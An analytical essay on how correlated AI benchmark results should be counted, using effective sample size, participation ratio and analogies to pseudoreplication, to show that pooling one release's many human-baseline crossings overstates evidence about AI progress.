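Epoch's median correlation between benchmarks is r = 0.73. If each benchmark's correlation with date is 0.5, the correlation remaining after controlling for date is 0.64, so the trend makes little difference. If each benchmark's correlation with date is 0.85, the remaining correlation is only 0.03. A correlation of 0.73 could therefore come from benchmarks that depart from their trends together or from benchmarks that depart from them almost independently.

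To remove the effect of release date from actual scores, Zhu fitted a trend line to each benchmark, subtracted it and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share before this adjustment and 59.6% after it. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 percentage points for this drop before starting, and reports the 14.9-point result as a miss. Also removing the effect of training compute, for the models where it was known, made little further difference.

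The 59.6% is a share of what the benchmarks still have in common after the adjustment, so it does not show how strongly they still correlate. Zhu's other figures allow a rough estimate of that correlation. Release date explains 50.5% of the variation in the first factor. If date affects the benchmarks only through that factor, and the factor explains 79% of a typical benchmark's variance, then date explains about 40% of that variance. Putting 40% into the formula lowers the mean correlation from 0.79 to about 0.65. The calculation is approximate because it treats all 12 benchmarks alike, but it suggests that release date accounts for less than half of the agreement between them.

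Part of the remaining agreement between benchmarks comes from differences between models that have little to do with passing human baselines. Zhu's sample includes small models and flagships released at similar times, and the same model can appear at several effort settings. A flagship at high effort will usually beat a small model at low effort on most tests. But the model that passes a human baseline is usually one of the strongest, run at its best setting, and benchmark scores could well agree less across such models.

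Kearns controlled for model size instead of date, using scores from 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. He then measured how far each model scored above or below the curve and correlated these differences between tasks. Controlling for size lowered the mean rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

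That 0.48 may be too low, because random error makes up a larger share of the variation in scores once the effect of size is removed. Most of the tasks have 250 questions, so a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about three points on one of them, and this error differs from task to task. But the figure may also be too high for separate benchmarks, which would not share a format and a scoring method as these 19 tasks from one benchmark do.

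Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. In his data, a conventional analysis gives one factor with 72% of the common variance. When he accounts for both size and the S-shaped relationship, the two largest factors hold 41% and 36%. But accounting for the S-shape alone gives 41% and 37%, so that adjustment, not removing size, breaks up the dominant factor. The drop in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence for the effect of size, because it comes from comparing correlations before and after size is removed.

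Taken at face value, the two adjustments leave moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. Neither adjustment isolates the leading models at a given time, which are much closer to one another than the models in either sample. Epoch notes that benchmarks can rank some models differently when all of them come from a short period. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for example, lead on different tests.

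## How many observations a set of crossings is worth

At correlations of 0.5 to 0.65, 20 crossings by one release are worth far fewer than 20 independent crossings as evidence about AI progress in general. A short formula gives the equivalent number of independent crossings for this use. The crossings are stronger evidence about the model that made them.

### Averaging results that share an error

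Suppose a forecaster has written down an expected date for each of 20 human baselines, and one release then passes all of them. For each baseline j, the forecaster records y_j, the number of months by which the crossing came early, and averages the 20 figures to find out whether AI progress is running ahead of the forecast. Each figure has three parts:

y_j = μ + a + b_j

Here μ is the average lead that AI releases have over the forecast, which is the quantity the forecaster wants to know. The term a is specific to this release and shifts all 20 crossings by the same amount. It covers such things as an unusually successful training run or a decision to publish early. The term b_j is specific to one baseline and covers such things as a weak comparison group or a poor forecast for that test.

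Let σ² be the total variance of y_j around μ. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of that variance that comes from a, the part that the whole cluster of crossings has in common. The average of m crossings then has a variance of:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / m

Averaging shrinks the second term, because the b_j errors partly cancel. It doesn't touch the first, because every crossing contains the same a. The average of n independent observations would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

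n_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 20 crossings and a ρ of 0.7, the denominator is 14.3 and the effective sample size is 1.4. Lizka's guess of three out of 20 would require a ρ of about 0.3.

Adding benchmarks soon stops helping. However large m becomes, the variance stays above ρσ², so the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

| ρ | 5 crossings | 20 crossings | 100 crossings | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
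| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting a release as one observation is exactly right only when ρ is 1. At any lower value, extra crossings add something, but at 0.7 they add little. Going from 20 benchmarks to 1,000 would add only 0.03 of an observation.

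Suppose that the errors in forecast crossing dates have a standard deviation of 12 months (σ = 12) and that the 20 crossings came 12 months early on average. If the crossings were independent, the standard error of the average would be 2.7 months. With normally distributed errors and a forecast that was right on average, the probability of an average lead of at least 12 months would be about four in a million. With a ρ of 0.7, the standard error is 10.1 months and the probability is about 12%. A forecaster who assumed independence would have concluded from one moderately early release that AI progress had accelerated greatly.

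The forecaster could do even worse by estimating σ from the 20 figures. Since a is the same for all of them, they differ only in b_j, and their standard deviation would be about 6.6 months instead of 12. Dividing that by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 1.5 months, about a seventh of the correct one. The close agreement between the 20 results would look like strong evidence, but much of that agreement comes from their shared cause. The size of a can't be estimated from one release's results, so estimating ρ requires many releases.

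### Which correlation to put in the formula

Some pairs of real benchmarks correlate more strongly than others. If the results have equal variances, replacing ρ with the average correlation over all pairs still gives the exact variance of a simple average. A weighted average that gives less weight to near-duplicates can have a somewhat lower variance.

After adjusting for release date or model size, correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 remain, which makes 20 crossings worth between 1.5 and 1.9 independent observations. Lizka's figure of three is therefore probably too high, unless the correlations are much lower among leading models than among models in general.

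A more specialised set of tests gives a similar answer. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of skills that a robot might need, such as judging distances or pointing to an object in a picture. The average rank correlation was 0.487, which is lower than in most studies of general benchmarks, but by the formula the 12 results are still worth only 1.9 observations. When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the effect of each model's general ability, which they estimated from nine other benchmarks, the average correlation fell to 0.250, and the 12 results would then be worth 3.2 observations.

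They also tested what happens when near-duplicate benchmarks each get full weight. Two pairs of benchmarks, including the two pointing tests, had rank correlations above 0.85. Merging each pair into one column moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the ranking by average score. Some models had apparently ranked high or low partly because the suite tested the same skill twice. Counting crossings also gives near-duplicates full weight.

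These figures are all correlations between scores, whereas the forecaster's ρ describes how early the crossings came. The two should be related, since a model that scores above the trend also tends to pass baselines early. But errors in the human baselines also affect the crossing dates, and a late release can shift every date without changing any score. The results are rough estimates, so the second decimal place of ρ doesn't matter.

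### Counting dimensions instead

Some researchers measure redundancy with the participation ratio, which estimates how many separate dimensions a set of scores has. It starts from the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, each of which is the amount of variance along one principal component:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If one component holds all the variance, the ratio is 1. If K components share it equally, the ratio is K.

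When all m benchmarks correlate equally, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (m − 1)ρ and the other m − 1 are each 1 − ρ. They add up to m, and their squares add up to m(1 + (m − 1)ρ²), so the formula becomes:

participation ratio = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

The formula for the participation ratio is the same as the one for the effective sample size except that ρ is squared, which can make the result much larger. For 20 benchmarks with a ρ of 0.7, the participation ratio is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 1.4. With a ρ of 0.3, they are 7.4 and 3.0.

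The numbers differ because the participation ratio measures how many ways models vary from one another, while the effective sample size measures how precisely an average is known. At a ρ of 0.3, the shared component holds a third of the variance, and 19 small components hold the rest. The small components raise the participation ratio, but they don't cancel an error in the shared one. Using the participation ratio as a sample size for judging the speed of AI progress would therefore overstate the evidence.

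*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied the participation ratio to 22 benchmarks and benchmark collections, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. For most of the 22, it made a table of which models passed which questions, subtracted each question's average pass rate so that easy and hard questions counted alike, and calculated the ratio from the remaining variation. The paper calls the result effective dimensionality.

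For version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao used 4,576 models' scores on the six benchmarks instead of on individual questions. The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7, with a range of 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups of models. If the scores had equal spreads and equal correlations, 1.7 dimensions would correspond to a ρ of about 0.7 and an effective sample size of 1.3. The conversion is approximate because they centred the scores without rescaling them, so benchmarks with a wider spread count for more.

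The six benchmarks contribute very unequally to the dimensionality. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, have a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing the instruction-following test IFEval changes it by 0.30. Once we know a model has passed a human baseline on BBH, a crossing on MMLU-Pro would therefore add little evidence about its general level, while a crossing on IFEval would add rather more.

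Baselines in different subjects can provide mostly the same information. MMLU-Pro has 14 subject categories, from biology to economics, but its subject scores have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1, so counting 14 subject baselines as 14 crossings would mostly repeat one result. Sha and Zhao get a much higher figure, 6.8, from the benchmark's individual questions. The subject scores are the better guide for crossings because a human baseline is an average over many questions.

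Sha and Zhao treat effective dimensionality as an upper bound, and their checks support this. Pass/fail data inflate it by a factor of about two. The programming benchmark BigCodeBench had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight or nine of its dimensions were stronger than those in randomly shuffled data, and only two or three appeared reliably in different halves of the sample.

One of their results is a reason to give a release's crossings more weight. They sorted the leaderboard's models by overall score and calculated the dimensionality for 500 models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers at the top train their models in more varied ways. Crossings usually come from leading models, so this group matters more than the average one, although the leaderboard covers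 only openly available models. Sorting by overall score also removes some of the variation that the scores share, which raises the dimensionality within each group. Even if 2.52 is right, the same approximate conversion gives an effective sample size of only about 1.65 out of six.

### The same problem in other sciences

Anthropologists met this problem in the nineteenth century. Edward Tylor's *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889) tabulated the marriage and family customs of about 350 peoples to find out which customs went together. For example, more than 30 peoples named parents after their children, and 22 of them also had husbands live with their wives' families. Chance would have produced about 11 such cases. Tylor saw such patterns as signs of causes that operated on all of humanity.

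According to *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?* (Eff, 2001), the statistician Francis Galton objected that peoples might share customs because they had borrowed them from one another or inherited them from common ancestors, and that Tylor could not draw conclusions about social evolution without allowing for this. *Parasites and politics*, a more recent critique of cross-cultural research, credits Galton with the point that traits from a common source are duplicate copies of an original. If several of Tylor's 22 cases were copies, the excess over chance would be less impressive than it looked.

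Survey researchers worked out the size of the effect because interviewing 20 people in one village is cheaper than travelling to 20 villages, but neighbours tend to give similar answers. In *Survey Sampling* (1965), the statistician Leslie Kish used the term "design effect" for the factor by which this similarity increases variance. For clusters of equal size m, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is the denominator in the formula for effective sample size.

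Even a small ρ can matter when the clusters are large. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and researchers interview 1,000 people, 20 in each of 50 villages. The design effect is 1.95, so the interviews are worth about 513 independent ones. If all 1,000 people lived in one village, the interviews would be worth only about 20 independent ones as evidence about the whole country. A list of crossings by one release resembles the survey of a single village, but with a much higher ρ.

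Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication, a name Hurlbert (1984) gave it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Suppose an ecologist fertilises one pond, leaves another alone and takes 20 water samples from each. The samples may show beyond doubt that the ponds differ, but they cannot show that fertiliser made the difference, because the ponds may have differed anyway and only one received the treatment. Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment's effect when the samples are replicated but the treatment is not, or when the replicates are not independent. He found it in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

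Hurlbert also describes pseudoreplication as testing a hypothesis with the wrong error term. The forecaster made this mistake by using the spread among one release's crossings to judge AI progress in general. That spread shows how much results vary between benchmarks, but judging progress requires knowing how much they vary between releases.

Biologists who compare species have the same problem. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that species on a branching family tree are not independent, so methods that assume independence overstate statistical significance. Suppose 20 species of bird have heavy beaks and large bodies because they inherited both from one common ancestor. A plot of beak size against body size would have 20 points, but the two traits might have evolved together only once. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) write that the paper forced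 comparative biologists to account for the family tree in their statistics.

Other fields have been slower to change. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited studies that compared countries. Only 42% of the articles on economic development and 8% of those on cultural values contained at least one analysis that allowed for links between countries. In simulations where two variables had no causal relationship, ordinary regression should have found one about 5% of the time, but it found one up to 77% of the time when neighbouring countries strongly resembled each other on both variables. Some common remedies, such as controlling for latitude, left the false positive rate above 50%.

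Cases chosen because they look unrelated may still not be independent. Anthropologists built the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample by dividing about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of related cultures and taking at most one from each, for a total of 186. Eff tested 1,700 variables in this sample and found that about 44% were still more alike in cultures that lived near each other. His test would have flagged about 10% by chance, so the selection had not made the cultures independent. Likewise, someone could choose one benchmark from each of 20 subjects and avoid near-duplicates such as BBH and MMLU-Pro. If one release made all 20 crossings, the crossings would still share a training run and a publication date.

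### Breadth as an objection

Counting 20 crossings as 1.4 observations may seem to discard real evidence, because it treats them almost the same as a single crossing. A model that passes human baselines in law, medicine and programming has shown a breadth of ability that no single crossing could show.

How many observations a set of crossings is worth depends on what someone wants to estimate. Suppose a researcher wants to know the share of a large set of tasks on which this model outperforms people. If the researcher draws 20 tasks at random and the model wins on all of them, the share is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. A win on a single random task would support a lower limit of only 5%. The 20 results count as 20 observations for this question because the researcher drew the tasks independently, however closely the scores of different models correlate. The model's general level is part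 of what the researcher is measuring, so it doesn't count as measurement error.

Now suppose we want to know how fast AI systems in general cross the human range. This model is only one such system, and its general level may not be typical. With a ρ of 0.7, going from one crossing to 20 reduces the standard error by only about 15%. Similarly, the ecologist can learn a lot about one pond from 20 water samples, but little about ponds in general.

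If someone asks in how many of 20 named fields AI had passed a particular human baseline by the end of 2026, the answer is a count, and correlation between the crossings doesn't change it. The effective sample size matters only when someone uses that count to draw conclusions about other systems, other fields or future years.

The objection is therefore right about breadth, but a list of crossings measures it poorly. Benchmarks are not a random sample of human work, and the list leaves out every test on which the model fell short. It also leaves out baselines that an earlier model had already passed, such as 12 of the 20 exam medians that GPT-4 clearly beat.

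A model that passes many human baselines shows breadth, which is itself a form of progress. If developers once needed a separate system for every task and can now cover dozens with one model, AI has changed in a way that chess ratings could not reveal. But measuring how fast breadth is growing requires comparing different releases on the same tests. OpenAI's exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 allow one such comparison, with one measurement of breadth for each model. Adding more exams would make both measurements more precise but would not provide a third.

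## Dependence between releases and among older milestones

A third release would give another measurement of breadth, but not necessarily an independent one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company, and even a rival's model may rely on the same techniques, hardware and training data. Treating each release as a cluster accounts for the causes that its crossings share, but not for anything that makes several releases early or late together.

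### Which unit to count

Releases belong to larger groups, and the smallest unit is a model at one reasoning-effort setting. The table for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index lists GPT-5.2 at four settings. The index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model, using the approach of Ho and colleagues. All four entries have the same score, 153.75, because they are the same model. Counting them separately would count one release four times.

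Counting releases can also exaggerate the number of advances. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders from then until June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's later edition of the scores, taken from the index on 1 September 2026, also has 17 leaders over that period. The table groups the leaders at each level.

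| Unit | What its members share | Number among the 17 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Release | One model and one publication date | 17 |
| Model family | Often a pretrained network, data and tuning methods | About 5, going by product names |
| Developer | Staff, computing budget and release policy | 3 (OpenAI 12, Anthropic 3, Google DeepMind 2) |
| Industry-wide method | A training technique that rivals also use | 2 (4 leaders before reasoning training, 13 with it) |

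Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, largely by rewarding correct solutions. The record rose 36.3 points between GPT-4 and the last of the 17 leaders, and 12.7 of those points came from OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, the first two leaders to use reasoning training. Four other leaders, Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, added only 1.8 points combined.

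Epoch AI treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and notes that some differences are within the margin of error. In the data behind its count, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. Recalculating the index for the September edition was enough to put Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points.

The right level of clustering depends on the question. OpenAI's habits are part of the answer when estimating how fast its own models improved, but a possible source of error when estimating how fast AI in general advances. Similarly, reasoning training is part of the progress made between 2024 and 2026, but anyone forecasting the next decade has to allow for the possibility that no comparable method appears. The cluster should therefore be large enough to contain any shared cause that could make the estimate misleading.

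### Twelve releases from three families

Suppose three developers each have one model family and release four models in it, making 12 releases. All three adopt reasoning training in the same period. For each release, a forecaster works out how many months early its crossings came on average, and then averages the 12 figures. Each release's lead has four parts:

lead = μ + t + f + r

As before, μ is the average lead that the forecaster wants to know. The term t is the effect of the shared training method and is the same for all 12 releases. The term f is specific to a family, and r to a release. Suppose that t accounts for 30% of the variance σ², f for 20% and r for 50%. Two releases from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, because they share t and f. Two from different families have a correlation of 0.3, because they share only t. The variance of the average is:

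σ²(0.3 + 0.2/3 + 0.5/12) = 0.41σ²

Averaging divides the family term by three and the release term by 12, but leaves the method term as it was. The 12 releases are worth 1/0.41, or about 2.4, independent ones. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Value of the 12 releases |
|---|---|
| All releases are independent | 12 |
| Correlation of 0.5 within a family, 0 between families | 4.8 |
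| Correlation of 1 within a family, 0 between families | 3 |
| Correlation of 0.5 within a family, 0.3 between families | 2.4 |
| All releases move together | 1 |

Counting each of the three families as one observation gives too few observations if the families are independent and too many if they share a method. More families would help only a little. Even if each of the 12 releases came from a different family, together they would be equivalent to only 2.8 independent observations, and adding more families could never raise the total above 3.3.

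Galton's two explanations for shared customs, common ancestry and borrowing, also apply to similarities between AI releases. Two releases may be built on the same pretrained network, or one developer may copy a rival's technique. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) reports that several fields first responded to such links by choosing balanced or unrelated samples.

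Keeping one release per family would not work well in this example. The forecaster would discard nine releases and still not remove t. The three remaining releases would provide only as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones.

### What different developers have in common

Four developers released their first reasoning models within six months. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and its list of early reasoning models.

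| Developer | Best earlier model | First reasoning model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024: 129.1 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 141.8 | 7.5 |

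Leading models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so three of the four developers gained more than a year's worth of progress at that rate. The scores are uncertain by several points, and the new models may have had other improvements. Google DeepMind gained much less, so the same method can help developers by different amounts. Reasoning training may not be the only shared cause, since an earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress to about April 2024, before any of these models came out.

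Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, can link releases more directly. *The One-Word Census* (2026) describes a model that has the same base as V3 and reasoning distilled from R1. This is probably DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which scored 137.1, four points above the original V3. If so, some of that gain came from R1 and was not a separate advance.

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, versus 13% at random.

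In the first of these datasets, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, company mattered more than accuracy, adding about 7 points compared with 5. Company names can also be a poor guide to lineage. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct link between them.

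Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of 130 models on a scale where 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. They compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, to keep distillation within a company from affecting the result. More accurate models were more alike, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend.

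Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of both results. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent errors will come from questions where the key is wrong. Good models will agree on those questions because they give the right answer.

Studies of AI "judges", models that evaluate other models' outputs or label data, differ on how much sharing a developer affects the correlation between models' errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 when choosing the better of two responses, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Six leading judges provided as much evidence as 1.88 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping data, found a clearer difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. With those figures,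 the 12 releases in the example would be equivalent to 2.3 independent ones instead of 2.4.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

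Average correlations can also understate how often many models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 that all of them got wrong. A simple statistical model based on the average correlation predicted far fewer, and a gap remained when only one model per provider family was included. If the same holds for passing human baselines, several developers could pass a baseline in the same few months more often than the average correlation suggests.

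Other evidence suggests more variety among models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a group of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that each model's writing became more uniform between 2024 and 2026, but different models' writing did not become more alike.

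None of these studies measured when models passed human baselines. Two models could make identical mistakes on hard questions even if one came out a year after the other. The error correlations are therefore evidence of shared influences, but not estimates of the correlation between release leads. One such influence may be training data. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), many leading models may draw on overlapping collections of web pages, including some derived from the Common Crawl archive. If test answers leaked into those pages, several companies' models could falsely appear to pass the same baselines.

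### Chess, Go and vision

The older milestones were not fully independent either. All six domains in the older record benefited from cheaper computing, so slower hardware progress would probably have delayed the milestones in all of them. The chess and draughts programs relied mainly on searching through possible moves. AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaStar all used deep neural networks, and DeepMind built the last two.

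If deep learning had become practical five years later, and nobody had found another way to reach the same level, AI would have crossed the upper human level in ImageNet, Go and StarCraft about five years later. The traversal time for ImageNet would still have been three years, because deep learning produced both crossings. But the time for StarCraft would have risen from about 20 years to 25, and the time for Go from over 30 to over 35. The times for chess, draughts and poker would not have changed.

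The shared method therefore changes only two of the six traversal times, each by a quarter or less. In the earlier example of release B, by contrast, delaying one model by six months changed the date of every crossing it made.

The correlations from the 12-release example can also be applied to the six older milestones, with chess and draughts in one group, ImageNet, Go and StarCraft in another, and poker on its own. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups and 0.3 between them, the six milestones are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. With 0.3 within groups and 0.1 between them, they are equivalent to 3.4. The lower correlations seem more plausible for traversal times, because a delay to deep learning would have changed those times little, but six cases are too few to estimate the correlations well.

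At the correlations found earlier, a single release's 20 crossings are worth 1.5 to 1.9 independent ones, less than a tenth of their number, while the older milestones are worth more than a third of theirs. But 12 releases from three developers are worth 2.4, which may be about as much as the entire older record. The older record is also a small sample, so leaving out the newer crossings would not give a precise estimate of traversal speed.

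### When there are only a few clusters

Larger clusters are more plausibly independent, but there are fewer of them. Suppose the forecaster decides that the three families are the right clusters and that they share no other cause. Their average leads are 4, 10 and 16 months. The mean of these averages is 10 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months and a standard error of 3.5 months.

The forecaster has estimated the standard deviation from only three numbers. If the family leads follow a normal distribution, there is a 22% chance that such an estimate is less than half the true value. A 95% confidence interval for three clusters therefore extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average, compared with about 1.96 for many clusters. Here it runs from −5 to 25 months, so the data don't show whether progress was faster or slower than expected. Using 1.96 would give an interval of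 3 to 17 months, which would suggest that progress is ahead of the forecast.

Using the 1.96 cutoff with three clusters would produce a false positive about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Common methods for clustered data can also produce too many false positives, because their approximations work well only with many clusters. Adding releases to the three families would make each family's average more precise, but the forecaster would still have only three averages for judging how much families differ.

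Unequal numbers of models per developer make this worse. Of the 13 leaders with reasoning training in Epoch AI's data, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. If all the variation were between developers, a simple average over the 13 models would be only as precise as an average over 1.6 equally weighted developers. Giving each developer equal weight would raise that number to three, but a third of the result would then depend on one Anthropic model.

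Even the wider interval, from −5 to 25 months, would be too narrow if the three families shared a training method. The effect of that method, t, does not show up in the spread between the family averages, just as the shared term a does not show up in the spread of one release's results. To estimate how much t varies, the forecaster would need data from several periods in which developers relied on different methods.

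## What pooling does to estimates of traversal speed

A forecaster with only three independent clusters gets an interval too wide to support many conclusions about traversal speed. Pooling counts the same few releases as dozens of data points, which narrows the interval without adding the information that would justify narrowing it. It usually changes the average as well.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, one new release passes the upper human baseline on twenty benchmarks, two years after an earlier release passed the lower baseline on all of them. This gives twenty invented traversal times of two years each. The example also includes four older traversal times, rounded from the case studies in the older record: 49 years for chess, 30 for Go, 20 for StarCraft and 3 for ImageNet.

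The four older ranges are not strictly comparable. As AI Impacts defines them, only the chess and Go ranges run from beginner to superhuman, and the time for Go is a minimum. The calculation treats all four as measurements of one quantity only to show the effect of pooling.

Because the times differ by large factors, it makes sense to average their logarithms. An ordinary average gives different answers for times and speeds. The four older times average 25.5 years, but their speeds average 10.9% of the range per year, which corresponds to 9.2 years. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is 17.2 years for the times and an equivalent 5.8% per year for the speeds.

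The natural logarithms of the older times are 3.892, 3.401, 2.996 and 1.099, with a mean of 2.847. The logarithm of two years is 0.693. Counting all twenty benchmarks separately gives a mean of:

(4 × 2.847 + 20 × 0.693) / 24 = 1.052

Converting back from logarithms gives 2.9 years. If the release counts once, the mean logarithm is (4 × 2.847 + 0.693) / 5 = 2.416, which converts to 11.2 years. The table shows the remaining steps.

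| Step | Older times alone | Release counted once | Twenty benchmarks counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| Mean of the logarithms | 2.847 | 2.416 | 1.052 |
| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 1.222 | 1.431 | 0.931 |
| Standard error | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.190 |
| Multiplier for a 95% interval | 3.18 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| Interval for the mean logarithm | 0.903 to 4.791 | 0.640 to 4.193 | 0.659 to 1.445 |
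| Geometric mean | 17.2 years | 11.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 95% interval | 2.5 to 120 years | 1.9 to 66 years | 1.9 to 4.2 years |

These intervals are for the average traversal time. The time for any one new domain would be less certain still.

The older average is sensitive to individual cases even without the new release. Using Go's maximum of 49 years instead of its minimum of 30 raises the average from 17.2 to 19.5 years. Dropping ImageNet, which has the narrowest range, raises it to 31 years. An interval of 2.5 to 120 years fairly reflects how little we can learn from four such different cases.

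### The release with the most benchmarks dominates

In the pooled sample, the new release supplies 20 of the 24 observations, so it has 83% of the weight. Chess has about 4%, although its 49 years of development involved many programs and teams. The weights depend on how many human baselines researchers recorded for each system, not on how much evidence each system provides about speed.

The next table keeps everything about AI progress the same and changes only the number of benchmarks that someone counts from the new release.

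| Benchmarks counted from the release | Geometric mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2 years | 2.5 to 120 years |
| 1 | 11.2 years | 1.9 to 66 years |
| 5 | 5.2 years | 1.8 to 15 years |
| 10 | 3.7 years | 1.9 to 7.3 years |
| 20 | 2.9 years | 1.9 to 4.2 years |
| 100 | 2.2 years | 2.0 to 2.4 years |

With enough benchmarks, the estimate approaches two years, whatever the other systems did. Splitting a large test such as MMLU-Pro into its subjects would have the same effect.

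A release with many benchmarks also outweighs other new releases. Suppose a second release took ten years to cross the human range, but only two benchmarks had the baselines needed to show it. Adding those two benchmarks to the pooled sample would raise the estimate only from 2.9 to 3.2 years. If each release counted once, the estimate would be 11.0 years.

### The error bars shrink without justification

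On the log scale, the interval for the pooled sample is about 4.5 times narrower than the one that counts the release once. Most of this comes from the larger apparent sample, since dividing by the square root of 24 instead of the square root of 5 makes the standard error 2.2 times smaller. The twenty identical values also reduce the standard deviation, which narrows the interval by another factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from multiplying the standard error by a smaller number, because 24 independent observations would give a fairly reliable estimate of the spread.

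All three reductions would be correct if each of the 24 times came from a separately built system. But 19 of them repeat the release's shared component, so the formula counts five systems as 24.

Pooling lowers the upper limit of the interval from 66 years to 4.2 but leaves the lower limit at about two years. Someone using the pooled interval would therefore conclude that an average traversal time of ten or twenty years was very unlikely, even though the five systems provide no basis for ruling it out.

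Counting the release only once may be too strict. At a correlation of 0.5, its effective sample size is 1.9. If the release gets that weight and each older traversal time keeps a weight of one, the estimate is 8.6 years, three times the pooled figure. A mixed-effects model can estimate such a weight from the data if there are enough releases.

### All the crossings share one gap between release dates

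Suppose one release in the example made all twenty lower crossings in January 2024, and another made all twenty upper crossings in January 2026. All twenty traversal times come from these two dates, so they repeat a single measurement of the time between the releases.

A single publishing decision can then shift the pooled estimate. If the developer had published the second model six months later, all twenty times would be 2.5 years and the pooled estimate would be 3.4 years. If it had published six months earlier, the times would be 1.5 years and the estimate would be 2.3 years. If the release were counted only once, the same changes would keep the estimate between 10.6 and 11.7 years.

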